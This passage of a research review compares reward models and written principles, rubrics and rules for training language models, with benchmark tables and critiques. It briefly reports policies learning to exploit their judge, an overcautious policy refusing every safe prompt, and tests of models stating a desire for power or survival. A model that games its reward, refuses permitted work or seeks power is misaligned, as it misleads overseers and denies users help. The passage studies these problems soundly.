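Sun and colleagues also used code to add a length bonus, citing the common preference for longer answers. On general questions, the bonus is 5 points times the answer's length divided by 1,024 tokens, so a 512-token answer gets 2.5 points. GPT-4 may also rate longer answers higher, so some of the 0.46-point gain may come from length. A developer who wrote an instruction favoring short answers would have to remove the bonus, because it would counteract the instruction.

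Changing the principles does change the reward model's verdicts. The table shows how often it agreed with human choices in Anthropic's data.

| Reward model | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| After preliminary training only, no principles | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| With principles about helpfulness | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| With principles about harmlessness | 59.2% | 71.2% |

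The principles barely improved agreement on the quality they described, and mostly lowered agreement on the other one. A developer may want this when the two qualities conflict, but the instruction made the model less sensitive to harm without making it noticeably better at recognising helpfulness.

The effect on policies was even smaller. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-70b for 20 to 50 steps under separate sets of principles for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then gave it multiple-choice questions about each quality. The helpfulness principles raised accuracy on the helpfulness questions from 0.90 to 0.92, but so did the honesty principles. These short runs provide little evidence that a particular instruction produces a particular change in the policy.

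### RewardAnything

Ten training principles are too few to show whether a reward model can follow new ones. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench. One principle is to gently tease the user about their question, which an ordinary reward model is unlikely to have learned to reward.

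RewardAnything is a reward model trained from Qwen3-8B. It reads one principle, one prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Ranking ten answers takes one call, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. However, each call takes more compute than a call to an ordinary reward model.

The labels come from other language models. For each principle and prompt, a group of models wrote answers that tried to follow the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the answers independently. An algorithm searched the judges' individual rankings for the longest sequence of answers whose order at least three of the four judges supported. It put any remaining answers at the bottom, so an answer that divided the judges could end up last. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent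 to 173,000 preference pairs, and no person checked them.

Yu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes 20 evaluations of the same list, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that match the consensus better than average. More serious mistakes lower the reward more. If the consensus scores for three answers are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

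RABench contains 1,002 rankings, each of about eight or nine answers. A scorer's accuracy is the share of pairs it puts in the right order, so guessing gives 50%.

| Scorer | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| FsfairX, a reward model with a fixed preference | 71.4% |
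| Qwen3-8B, prompted, before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and run without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything with supervised training | 62.3% |

Supervised training, in which the model imitates finished evaluations, made the model worse than it was before any training. Yu and colleagues think it memorised the examples, whereas reinforcement learning taught it something that carried over to new principles. The supervised version only loosely resembles SALMON's approach, though they describe the two as similar, because SALMON's reward model learns to output a number that ranks two answers and never imitates a written evaluation.

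### How much of the RABench score comes from the principle?

The correct order in RABench is the consensus of the same four language models that labelled the training data. GPT-4.1 is one of them, so its 82.5% partly measures agreement with itself, and RewardAnything was trained to imitate all four. Two people checked each ranking, and the benchmark keeps only those that both accepted, which should remove obvious mistakes. But the checkers only decided whether a finished ranking was valid, which is easier than producing one and may leave in biases the four models share.

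General quality also explains much of the score. FsfairX, which wasn't trained to follow principles, reached 71.4%. Yu and colleagues say they gave other reward models the principle on a different benchmark, RM-Bench, but don't say whether they did so here. RewardAnything's own results are therefore clearer evidence. It beat guessing by 17 points without a principle and by 32 points with one.

A scorer can do this well without a principle because of how the answers were collected. The models that wrote them included tiny open models and leading commercial ones, and all were told to follow the principle. A stronger model usually follows the principle better and also writes a better answer in general, so a scorer that only recognises good writing will often choose correctly. A reversal test would separate recognising good writing from applying the principle, but RABench doesn't allow one because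 it uses a new set of answers for each principle and prompt.

The gain from training may also be smaller than it looks. Yu and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. An accuracy of 71.3% should give a τ of about 0.43. FsfairX fits this pattern, but the untrained Qwen3-8B has a τ of 0.53, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 76%. Some of Qwen3-8B's output may have been tied, incomplete or unreadable and counted as wrong in the accuracy figure. If so, part of RewardAnything's gain came from learning to produce usable output, and its judgement improved by about 6 points rather than 11.

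GPT-4.1 did as well as RewardAnything on these principles with no special training, and DeepSeek-V3 came close. The case for an instructable reward model is therefore mainly that it is much cheaper than a judge like GPT-4.1. RewardAnything has 8 billion parameters, and a developer can run it on a consumer graphics card.

### A policy trained on one instruction

Yu and colleagues also tested whether RewardAnything could train a policy. They wrote one safety instruction, which called for refusing harmful requests, refusing fewer harmless ones, and refusing gently while offering an alternative. The instruction wasn't among the 200 principles, and it ranked goals that can conflict. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, using RewardAnything's scores as the only reward.

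The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original model did. It still refused most unsafe ones, but more of its refusals were warm and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also preferred the trained policy's general answers to those of the original model and those of a policy trained the same way against a Skywork reward model.

Developers would care most about this use, and one written instruction did produce the requested behaviour. But the Skywork reward model was a weak baseline, because it has a fixed preference and was never built to favour gentle refusals. The experiment didn't include a policy trained with an ordinary LLM judge given the same instruction, so it doesn't show whether training RewardAnything was worthwhile. GPT-4.1 was also a poor choice of evaluator for answer quality, because RewardAnything was trained on its labels.

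### Reward models that write their own principles

Some reward models write their own principles instead of taking them from the developer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DeepSeek-GRM, built from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The model writes principles suited to the question, criticises the answers in light of them, and then scores each answer from 1 to 10.

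Training starts with examples in which the model gave its highest score to the answer marked best in the preference data, excluding questions that it got right on every attempt. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 when the best answer gets the highest score and −1 when it doesn't. The model therefore learns to write whatever principles lead to the verdicts in its training data.

In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself made almost no difference, changing its accuracy from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only the principles whose scores had matched the correct verdict, its accuracy was 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B gained more, rising from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filtered results show how much good principles could help, but a developer couldn't apply the filter to new questions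 because it requires the correct verdicts.

DeepSeek-GRM can also use more computation to improve its scoring. It evaluates the same answers several times, writing new principles each time, and adds up the scores. A second reward model can discard the weaker evaluations before the scores are added. This is useful when the developer wants generally good answers and doesn't know which criteria matter for each question. It doesn't help a developer who wants short answers, because users can't supply their own principles to models of this kind (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *RLBFF*).

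### Principles taken from human feedback

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia wanted a reward model that accepts the user's principle but learns from human judgements. They started with about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written comments per answer. DeepSeek-V3 extracted principles from the comments and recorded whether the answer satisfied each one. For example, it turned a comment that the code lacks explanations into "includes inline comments: no". It also had to quote the words that supported each principle, because otherwise it tended to invent principles.

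The researchers then dropped principles that an answer only partly satisfied, and kept a principle only if all the other annotators had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 examples, which contain 1,414 different principles. More than half of these are a single word, such as "clarity". In a small check, the majority verdict of three people agreed with the extracted result 88.9% of the time.

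Their faster reward model, built on Llama-3.3-70B, reads the conversation and a principle and predicts "Yes" or "No". The reward is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

An answer with a 90% probability of "Yes" scores 2.2, and one with 60% scores 0.4. The model needs only one token and takes less than a tenth of a second per task, while reward models that reason first take more than ten seconds.

Under the principle "conciseness", this reward model would score an answer on whether it is concise, not on whether it is shorter than another answer. A policy could still gain by shortening an answer that is already short enough, because the score has no upper limit. For example, raising the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 99.9% raises the score from 4.6 to 6.9.

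Wang and colleagues also built a slower version that reasons before it answers, and used it to train Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. With an ordinary reward model trained on similar data, the score rose only to 47.5. The ordinary model didn't reason, so the principles may not account for the whole difference. The experiment also doesn't test steering, because each prompt used the principle that came from its own human feedback.

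### An outside test with human labels

Wang and colleagues tested RewardAnything on PrincipleBench, a benchmark of 487 human-labeled pairs. Its seven principles cover clarity, accuracy, relevance, repetition, language, essential information and the requirements of the prompt. Three people judged every answer, and the benchmark includes only principles on which all three agreed. The researchers also tested R3, an instructable reward model whose criteria come from the annotation guidelines of more than ten earlier datasets.

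| Reward model | Reads the principle | Score on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's one-token model | Yes | 91.6 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | No | 89.5 |
| Nvidia's reasoning model | Yes | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything | Yes | 73.5 |
| R3 | Yes | 67.2 |

RewardAnything did much worse than a model that never saw the principle. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model that compares answers gets credit only if it picks the better answer in both orders. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time with the better answer first and 65.1% with it second, but only 62.6% in both orders. RewardAnything is also far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models at the top of the table, which had the advantage of training on data from the same Nvidia project that supplied the test.

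These caveats make the comparison less damaging for RewardAnything, but the ordinary model's score of 89.5 is a problem for the benchmark. Reading the principle raised the score by only about two points, or ten of the 487 pairs. Clear, accurate and relevant answers are usually good answers, so a reward model can do well here by recognising general quality. PrincipleBench has the human labels that RABench lacks, but its instructions are too familiar to test whether a model would follow an unusual one.

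The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. RewardAnything lost eight points on RABench without reasoning, whereas Nvidia's reasoning model scored eight points below its one-token model on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on correctness, because most of their earlier training rewarded it, and overlook qualities such as clarity and repetition. If that is right, a reasoning reward model could neglect an instruction about style even when it explains its verdict at length.

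Wang and colleagues also corrected RewardAnything's score on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a subtly wrong one regardless of style. Yu and colleagues had reported 86.4%, the highest score in their comparison. Under the standard formula, which gives the benchmark's four subject areas equal weight, the score is 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% for RM-R1, a model that writes its own criteria.

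Nvidia's own results suggest that its reward model doesn't always use a principle according to its meaning. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the one-token model scored 74.0% with the principle "accuracy" and 70.1% with "accuracy of information", which means nearly the same. On the reasoning questions, where one answer is right and the other wrong, it scored 74.5% with "ethical compliance" and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". Some of these differences may be noise, but a developer probably wouldn't guess that a principle about ethics works better on reasoning questions, and would need labelled examples to find out.

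## What does a written instruction leave out?

An instruction such as "prefer shorter answers" leaves out how much quality the developer would give up for brevity. It could mean at least three different rules. A tie-break picks the shortest of the answers that are about equally good. A weight subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each token, so that utility = quality − λ × length. A cap picks the best answer within a length limit. The table applies all three to answers about the wine stain, with invented quality scores.

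| Answer | Quality (0 to 10) | Tokens | Tie-break (scores within 0.5 count as equal) | Weight (λ = 0.02) | Cap (100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, reasons, bleach warning, advice on dried stains | 9.0 | 220 | Wins | 4.6 | Too long |
| Steps, reasons, bleach warning | 8.0 | 110 | Loses | 5.8, wins | Too long |
| Steps only | 6.5 | 45 | Loses | 5.6 | Wins |

Each rule also needs a number. With a weight λ, the longest answer wins if λ is below about 0.009, the shortest wins if λ is above about 0.023, and the middle one wins in between. Raising the cap to 150 tokens, or treating scores within 1.0 as equal, also makes the middle answer win. The developer's sentence contains none of these numbers, so the judge has to supply them.

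A tie-break can also produce contradictory verdicts when the judge compares answers in pairs. Suppose the judge prefers the shorter of two answers whose scores are within 1.5 points of each other. Among three answers, the middle one could then beat the longest and the shortest could beat the middle one, while the longest beats the shortest because it scores 2.5 points higher. A reward model trained on these verdicts must get at least one wrong, because no set of single scores for the answers fits all three. In direct judging, the policy could move from long answers to medium-length ones and then to short ones, with each step counting as a tie. This may have contributed to the drop in quality under the tie-break prompt in Guo and colleagues' length experiment, which wasn't designed to test it.

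Comparisons made by people would reveal the missing number. If someone uses a weight and prefers the middle answer to both of the others, their λ must lie between 0.009 and 0.023. With more comparisons, a developer can fit

P(first answer preferred) = σ(a·Δq − b·Δℓ)

where Δq and Δℓ are the first answer's quality and length minus the second's, and λ is b/a. If the fit gives a = 1.2 and b = 0.018, λ is 0.015, which means the person would give up one point of quality to save about 67 tokens. The fit needs quality scores from someone who ignores length. The same data can help to identify the rule, since length matters only between close scores under a tie-break, while under a cap the choice changes abruptly at the limit. A reward model trained on such labels can learn the exchange rate without anyone having to name it.

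### Conditions that people don't mention

People often can't list everything that affects their choices, even when they choose fairly consistently. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) gives an example from group conversations, where a language model has to decide when to step in. The researchers collected four human votes on the best reaction at each of 50 points in conversations. A judge using their first rubric agreed with the annotators at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers studied the disagreements, they found that annotators considered the state of the exchange before considering the proposed reaction.

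After the researchers revised the rubric, the kappa rose to 0.70. They measured this on 50 labelled points, apparently the same ones whose disagreements guided the revision, so agreement may be lower on new conversations. The judge now matched an individual annotator's vote 66% of the time, whereas two annotators matched each other 47% of the time. It reflected what a typical annotator wanted, which may not be what an individual user wants. When the researchers used the first rubric for learning, it had also led to a rule that the model should intervene after a fixed number of turns, which none of the annotators had endorsed.

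An instruction to be brief probably has unstated conditions. A developer may want a one-line answer to "what's the capital of Peru?" and a full one to "can I take these two medicines together?", but realize this only after seeing a dangerously short answer to the second. Yu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer-service chatbot may need brief answers and a research assistant may need detailed ones. The judge should then score the same two answers differently for each product.

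Some preferences depend on the individual user, and no general instruction can anticipate them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They had a language model classify corrections from real conversations by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

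A developer can keep adding conditions to the prompt, but someone has to think of each one. Bao and colleagues argue that even a large number of carefully written principles can't be guaranteed to cover what people want in every context.

### When two instructions conflict

Longer instructions also create more chances for conflict. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) discusses an OpenAI project that funded teams to gather public input on how AI should behave. Most teams produced general principles. The paper objects that it isn't obvious when an answer upholds a principle, or what to do when two principles contradict each other.

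"Prefer shorter answers" and "include safety warnings" conflict over the bleach warning. The developer can rank them, and Yu and colleagues' definition of a principle allows for several criteria in order of priority. But ranking solves only part of the problem. If warnings always come first, an answer with five warnings about unlikely dangers beats a short answer with the one that matters, while putting brevity first favors leaving out even that one. The developer probably wants warnings about serious risks and few others, which depends on how much added length a given gain in safety justifies.

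### General and specific principles

Instead of a long list of principles, a developer can write a single general one and leave the details to the judge. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They chose five worrying traits, including a stated desire for power and a tendency to seek risk, and wrote four principles against each. As in Constitutional AI, they had a judge label pairs of answers under these principles and trained a reward model on the labels. For comparison, they trained another on labels from principles that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

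At 175 billion parameters, the general reward model was only slightly worse at detecting the five traits, even though its instruction never mentioned them. It also recognised ordinary harmful answers better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated a policy trained with the general principle almost as harmless as one trained with a constitution aimed at specific harms. The general policy was also less likely than the specific one to state a desire for power or survival, which the specific constitution hadn't targeted.

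These results depend on the judge already having a suitable idea of what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this idea comes from the judge's training data. If some perspectives are more common in that data, the judge may favour them, and developers would find this hard to detect before releasing the model. Kundu and colleagues describe the same drawback, writing that a short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model".

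"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" reports that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. A preference for brevity also needs a specific principle. "Do what's best for humanity" gives a judge no reason to prefer a 45-token response to a 110-token one, so its verdict would depend on any length bias it already had. A general principle is more useful when the developer wants roughly what the judge already favours.

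The form of a principle can matter as well as its scope. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a small judge, Llama-3-8B, 185 principles one at a time and compared its choices with existing preference labels for 1,800 conversations. Positive wordings such as "choose the response that is most reliable" matched people's choices better than negative ones such as "least unreliable". Principles about behaviour also did better than those about character traits.

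Models trained on a constitution followed the negative principles well but had trouble with the positive ones, perhaps because it is easier for a policy to learn to avoid something than to learn a desirable quality that can take many forms. A wording that makes the judge agree with people therefore isn't necessarily the one from which the policy learns best. Kyrychenko and colleagues also cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15 and kept strong results on safety tests, so many of the original principles probably added little.

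### How much can expert feedback add to the prompt?

If an instruction is incomplete, an expert can score some answers and explain the scores, and the developer can add those explanations to the judge's prompt. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton measured how much this helps. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on the research plans mentioned earlier, and they trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. In each case, the judge started as the same model as the policy. A stronger Claude model played the expert, writing detailed feedback and scoring each answer.

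Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 marked answers. The average score rose by 39 points for the stories and by 18 for the research plans. They treated these gains as the maximum and measured what share each method achieved with fewer marked answers.

To put the feedback into words, they gave the expert model ten answers with the marks and reasoning of both the expert and the judge, and it wrote a rubric for weighing the answers' qualities. They generated several rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert on other answers, and trained the policy on the judge's scores. Every 50 steps, they had the expert mark another 100 answers. If the expert's score had fallen, they collected new feedback and wrote new rubrics.

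The other approach was to fine-tune the judge on the expert's feedback. This changes the judge's weights and makes it, in effect, a trained reward model that still writes out its reasoning.

| How the judge was prepared | Share of the maximum gain: stories, Qwen3-8B | Share of the maximum gain: research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's original prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Given expert feedback in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer marked answers | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
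| Fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For Qwen3-8B, better instructions raised the gain from about 3 points to 14. For Haiku 4.5, they added nothing, because the original prompt already achieved 39%. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model may benefit less from explicit guidance. But fine-tuning recovered the other 61%, so the feedback contained information that Haiku needed and couldn't use from its prompt.

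Further rounds of feedback barely helped either policy once the first new rubric was in place. Examples were usually less effective than rubrics. When Ye and Benton put five of the expert's complete evaluations in the judge's prompt, the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner. Qwen3-8B with separate examples for each story topic was an exception. It again recovered about 35%, but used around 5,000 marked answers.

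Writing each rubric took only ten marked answers, but the Qwen3-8B run with rubrics used about 3,000. Most of these were for choosing between rubrics and checking whether training still improved the stories.

The expert's written feedback mattered in fine-tuning too. A Qwen3-8B judge trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update, even with as much data as the most successful version. A judge trained only on the written feedback did as well as one that also received the scores.

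The expert in these experiments was another language model, given the same open-ended grading prompt as the judge. The gap between the two therefore came from how well each model could apply the prompt. A person may also have preferences they can't explain, which written feedback would leave out. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

### Faults that a general instruction doesn't identify

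If a judge is told only to choose the better answer, it must identify the flaws in the worse one without guidance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how often judges do this. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had a language model plant four kinds of fault, one at a time, to produce 2,000 flawed answers. One fault, for example, removes the condition from a database command, so that it deletes all the users instead of only the inactive ones.

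Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every flawed answer twice, once with feedback on how to fix the fault and once without. Feedback raised the share of faults that Gemini fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and it helped Qwen more. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the fault, using the explanation of the fault.

The same judge also compared the two revisions without that explanation. The table covers only pairs in which the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not, so a judge that noticed the fault should have preferred the fixed one. It also includes results from a second test with 1,000 real conversations in which users complained about an answer.

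| Model that revised the answers | Source of the faults | Pairs | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 205 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 574 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real conversations | 215 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real conversations | 274 | 54% |

The judge scored 54.6%, but it didn't necessarily prefer the faulty answer in all the other cases, because it could declare a tie. It often couldn't tell which revision had fixed the fault unless it was given a one-sentence description of the fault from the user who had complained. A developer can't put such a description in a general instruction, because the fault is different in each answer.

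The paper's title overstates its results. When the judge compared an original answer with its faulty copy, it preferred the original in at least 96.6% of cases for every type of fault, so it can detect these faults when little else differs. The revisions in the table also differed in other ways, and an analysis of the changes suggests the judge gave too much weight to style. The pairs with Gemini's revisions also contain harder faults, because Gemini had failed to fix them without help.

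Models seem to be worse at judging faults they can't fix without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one revision had removed the fault. It chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same fault without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. If a judge and the policy tend to miss the same faults, rewording the judge's instruction may not help much, though the study didn't test different wordings.

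The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted faults. When people checked whether revisions had fixed the problem, they agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real complaints. The judge may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as errors in the 34% row. The researchers expect their findings to apply to training too, but they didn't train a policy.

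### Learning the instruction from labels

A developer who can't put a preference into words can label some pairs and have a language model try to describe it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They show a model one labelled pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, then group similar principles and keep one from each group. A judge applies each remaining principle to all the labelled pairs, and the researchers discard those that rarely apply or predict the labels badly. The best few become the judge's instruction.

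The researchers tested the method on general preferences, using 65 labelled pairs to find the principles and another 65 to check them. With the original labels, the principles did not improve on GPT-4o's default prompt, because the model already agreed with most of the choices. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected became the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of these labels by default and 66% with the new principles. With 324 labelled pairs, the gain was smaller, from 34% to 61%.

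Reversed labels are an extreme test, but they show that a few dozen comparisons can produce an instruction that overrides much of a judge's default preference. The judge also has to be able to follow the instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels when given principles that worked for GPT-4o.

Findeis and colleagues also looked for differences between groups of people in PRISM. The principles for one group suggested a preference for concise answers, while those for another often favoured more detail. The groups had only 30 and 80 labelled pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs they had used to generate them. The principles are therefore possible explanations of those choices and may not predict new ones.

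The researchers describe written principles as a "lossy" compression of the labels. Several different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and it's possible that none of them matches the reasons people had. The researchers say a conventional reward model may be preferable when accuracy is critical.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where people and the judge disagree. The judge's task is to predict which of two programs a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. For each labelled pair, the judge gives a verdict with reasons, and a language model guesses the reasons behind the human choice. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads these records and describes what the judge tends to miss, overrate or underrate. The resulting guidance, which includes general advice and separate advice for categories such as web design and games,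 goes into the judge's prompt, and the judge's weights don't change.

Guidance alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 60.4% to 64.4% on new pairs. The full system, which also compares the programs on separate criteria, reached 66.3%. Guidance from this dataset raised the judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 67.7% on a different set of web-development comparisons, without using any labels from that set. The judge still got about a third of the original test pairs wrong, and some human choices may be too inconsistent for a judge to predict from any instruction.

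Li, Cvejić and colleagues used 20% of their dataset, about 950 labelled pairs, to write the guidance. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a comparison of two summaries costs $0.67. At that price, the 950 labels would cost about $630, and the 65 that Findeis and colleagues used would cost about $44. Comparing programs takes longer than comparing summaries, so $630 is probably too low. Even so, both methods need far fewer labels than the tens of thousands that developers often collect for a reward model, and a developer can read and edit the result.

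However, the labels have to reflect the new preference. A developer who wants shorter answers can't learn the right instruction from old labels that favoured thorough ones. A learned principle such as "prefer the more concise answer" still doesn't include a value for λ. Findeis and colleagues suggest extending their method with a regression that gives each principle a weight, which could estimate λ from the same labels.

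## What changes when the instruction becomes a list of criteria?

A rubric splits the preference instruction into separate criteria and gives each one a weight. The judge checks an answer against every criterion, giving either a yes or no or a score, and code combines the results into a reward. The developer therefore decides how much brevity counts relative to other qualities, which an instruction like "prefer shorter answers" leaves to the judge.

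### Calculating the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if answer y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. The table applies the formula to the two wine-stain answers, using invented weights.

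| Criterion | Weight | 110-token answer | 45-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct steps | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against bleach | 2 | Yes | No |
| Explains why cold water works | 1 | Yes | No |
| Uses no more than 60 tokens | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.80 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

If the developer raises the weight of brevity from 2 to 4, the long answer gets 8/12, or 0.67, and the short one gets 9/12, or 0.75. The short answer wins whenever brevity weighs more than 3, the combined weight of the warning and the explanation that the short answer leaves out. If the judge gave only an overall verdict, the developer would have to estimate this threshold from the judge's choices.

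A 55-token answer that gives the steps and the bleach warning would score 0.90 under the original weights, higher than both of these. The policy can therefore score higher by keeping the warning and cutting the explanation, whereas "prefer shorter answers" doesn't specify what to cut.

But someone still has to choose the weights, and a quality that isn't on the list adds nothing to the reward. Advice on dried stains, however useful, would only use up tokens, though a judge giving an overall verdict might have given credit for it. The yes-or-no length check also gives answers of 61 and 600 tokens the same score, and a reply of "I don't know" would still get 0.20 for being short.

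Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" in place of numbers, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This leaves the weighting to the judge again, but it takes far fewer judge calls. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so checking every criterion separately would take about 120 calls per prompt instead of 16. Policies trained with the single rating also did better overall in these experiments, though explicit weights are easier to inspect and change.

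### Rules added to a reward model

An early use of such a list at OpenAI kept the reward model and added the criteria to its score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. They wanted the policy to refuse unsafe requests briefly and without judging the user, and to answer safe requests that merely sound dangerous. A prompted language model estimated the probability that statements such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language" were true of an answer. The total reward was

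R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_rm is the reward model's score and the φᵢ are these probabilities, along with a few combinations of them. There were between 18 and 23 of these features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse or refuse with empathy.

The researchers fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They had a model write four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the written rules determined how the four should rank. For each pair of a better and a worse answer, the loss was

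max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the reward model scores a judgmental refusal 0.4 points above a polite one that is otherwise the same. The weight on "judgmental" then has to be −1.4 or lower to put the polite refusal a full point ahead. The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Human labels were necessary only for tuning the grader's prompts, and 518 labelled answers were enough for that.

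For comparison, annotators who knew the rules well rated four answers to each of the same safety prompts. The team trained a reward model on those ratings and the helpfulness data. In both cases, the new data also included ideal answers for the policy to imitate before reinforcement learning. People then evaluated the resulting policies.

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
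|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness reward model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it favours a balance between them. The policy trained with the rules had the highest F1 score, but the policy trained on human labels was the safest. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, the human-label policy avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the rules. A developer who can't tolerate unsafe answers might accept more needless refusals in exchange for fewer unsafe answers.

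The human-label policy was overcautious partly because its data had gaps. After the first training run, it refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, because the comparisons contained too few refusals of safe requests with low ratings. The annotators had detailed guidelines, but the researchers still had to repair the data before running the comparison in the table.

Mu and colleagues also added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The policy became safer and its needless refusals fell by 10%. A developer may therefore be able to correct an old reward model without relabelling its data or retraining it. The reward model was still useful, though. When the team scored answers to safety prompts with the rules alone, needless refusals rose slightly, perhaps because the rules didn't list everything that makes an answer helpful.

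This approach needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged the individual statements correctly 93.6% of the time, but the next largest was correct only 74.8% of the time.

### One rubric for every prompt, or one for each

A fixed rubric can include correctness as a criterion, but it can't specify what the correct answer to each question contains. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric includes a criterion for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, the dose in the reference answer, so a judge can check for that figure even if it couldn't produce the right dose itself.

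Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewards from GPT-4o mini and compared rubrics written for each prompt with a fixed rubric that gave equal weight to being correct, complete, concise and helpful. The fixed rubric did worse, and the researchers attribute this to it missing the specific requirements of each question.

The weights may also have contributed. Conciseness makes up a quarter of the fixed rubric. In the rubrics that a model writes for each prompt, it appears only where the model rates it as relevant, and then only as an "Optional" criterion. Under the researchers' numerical weights, one such criterion makes up about 5% of a typical rubric. A developer who wants short answers would have to add a conciseness criterion to every rubric and give it a much larger weight.

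The researchers also tested who should write the rubric. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written criteria, and evaluated the policies on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
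| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

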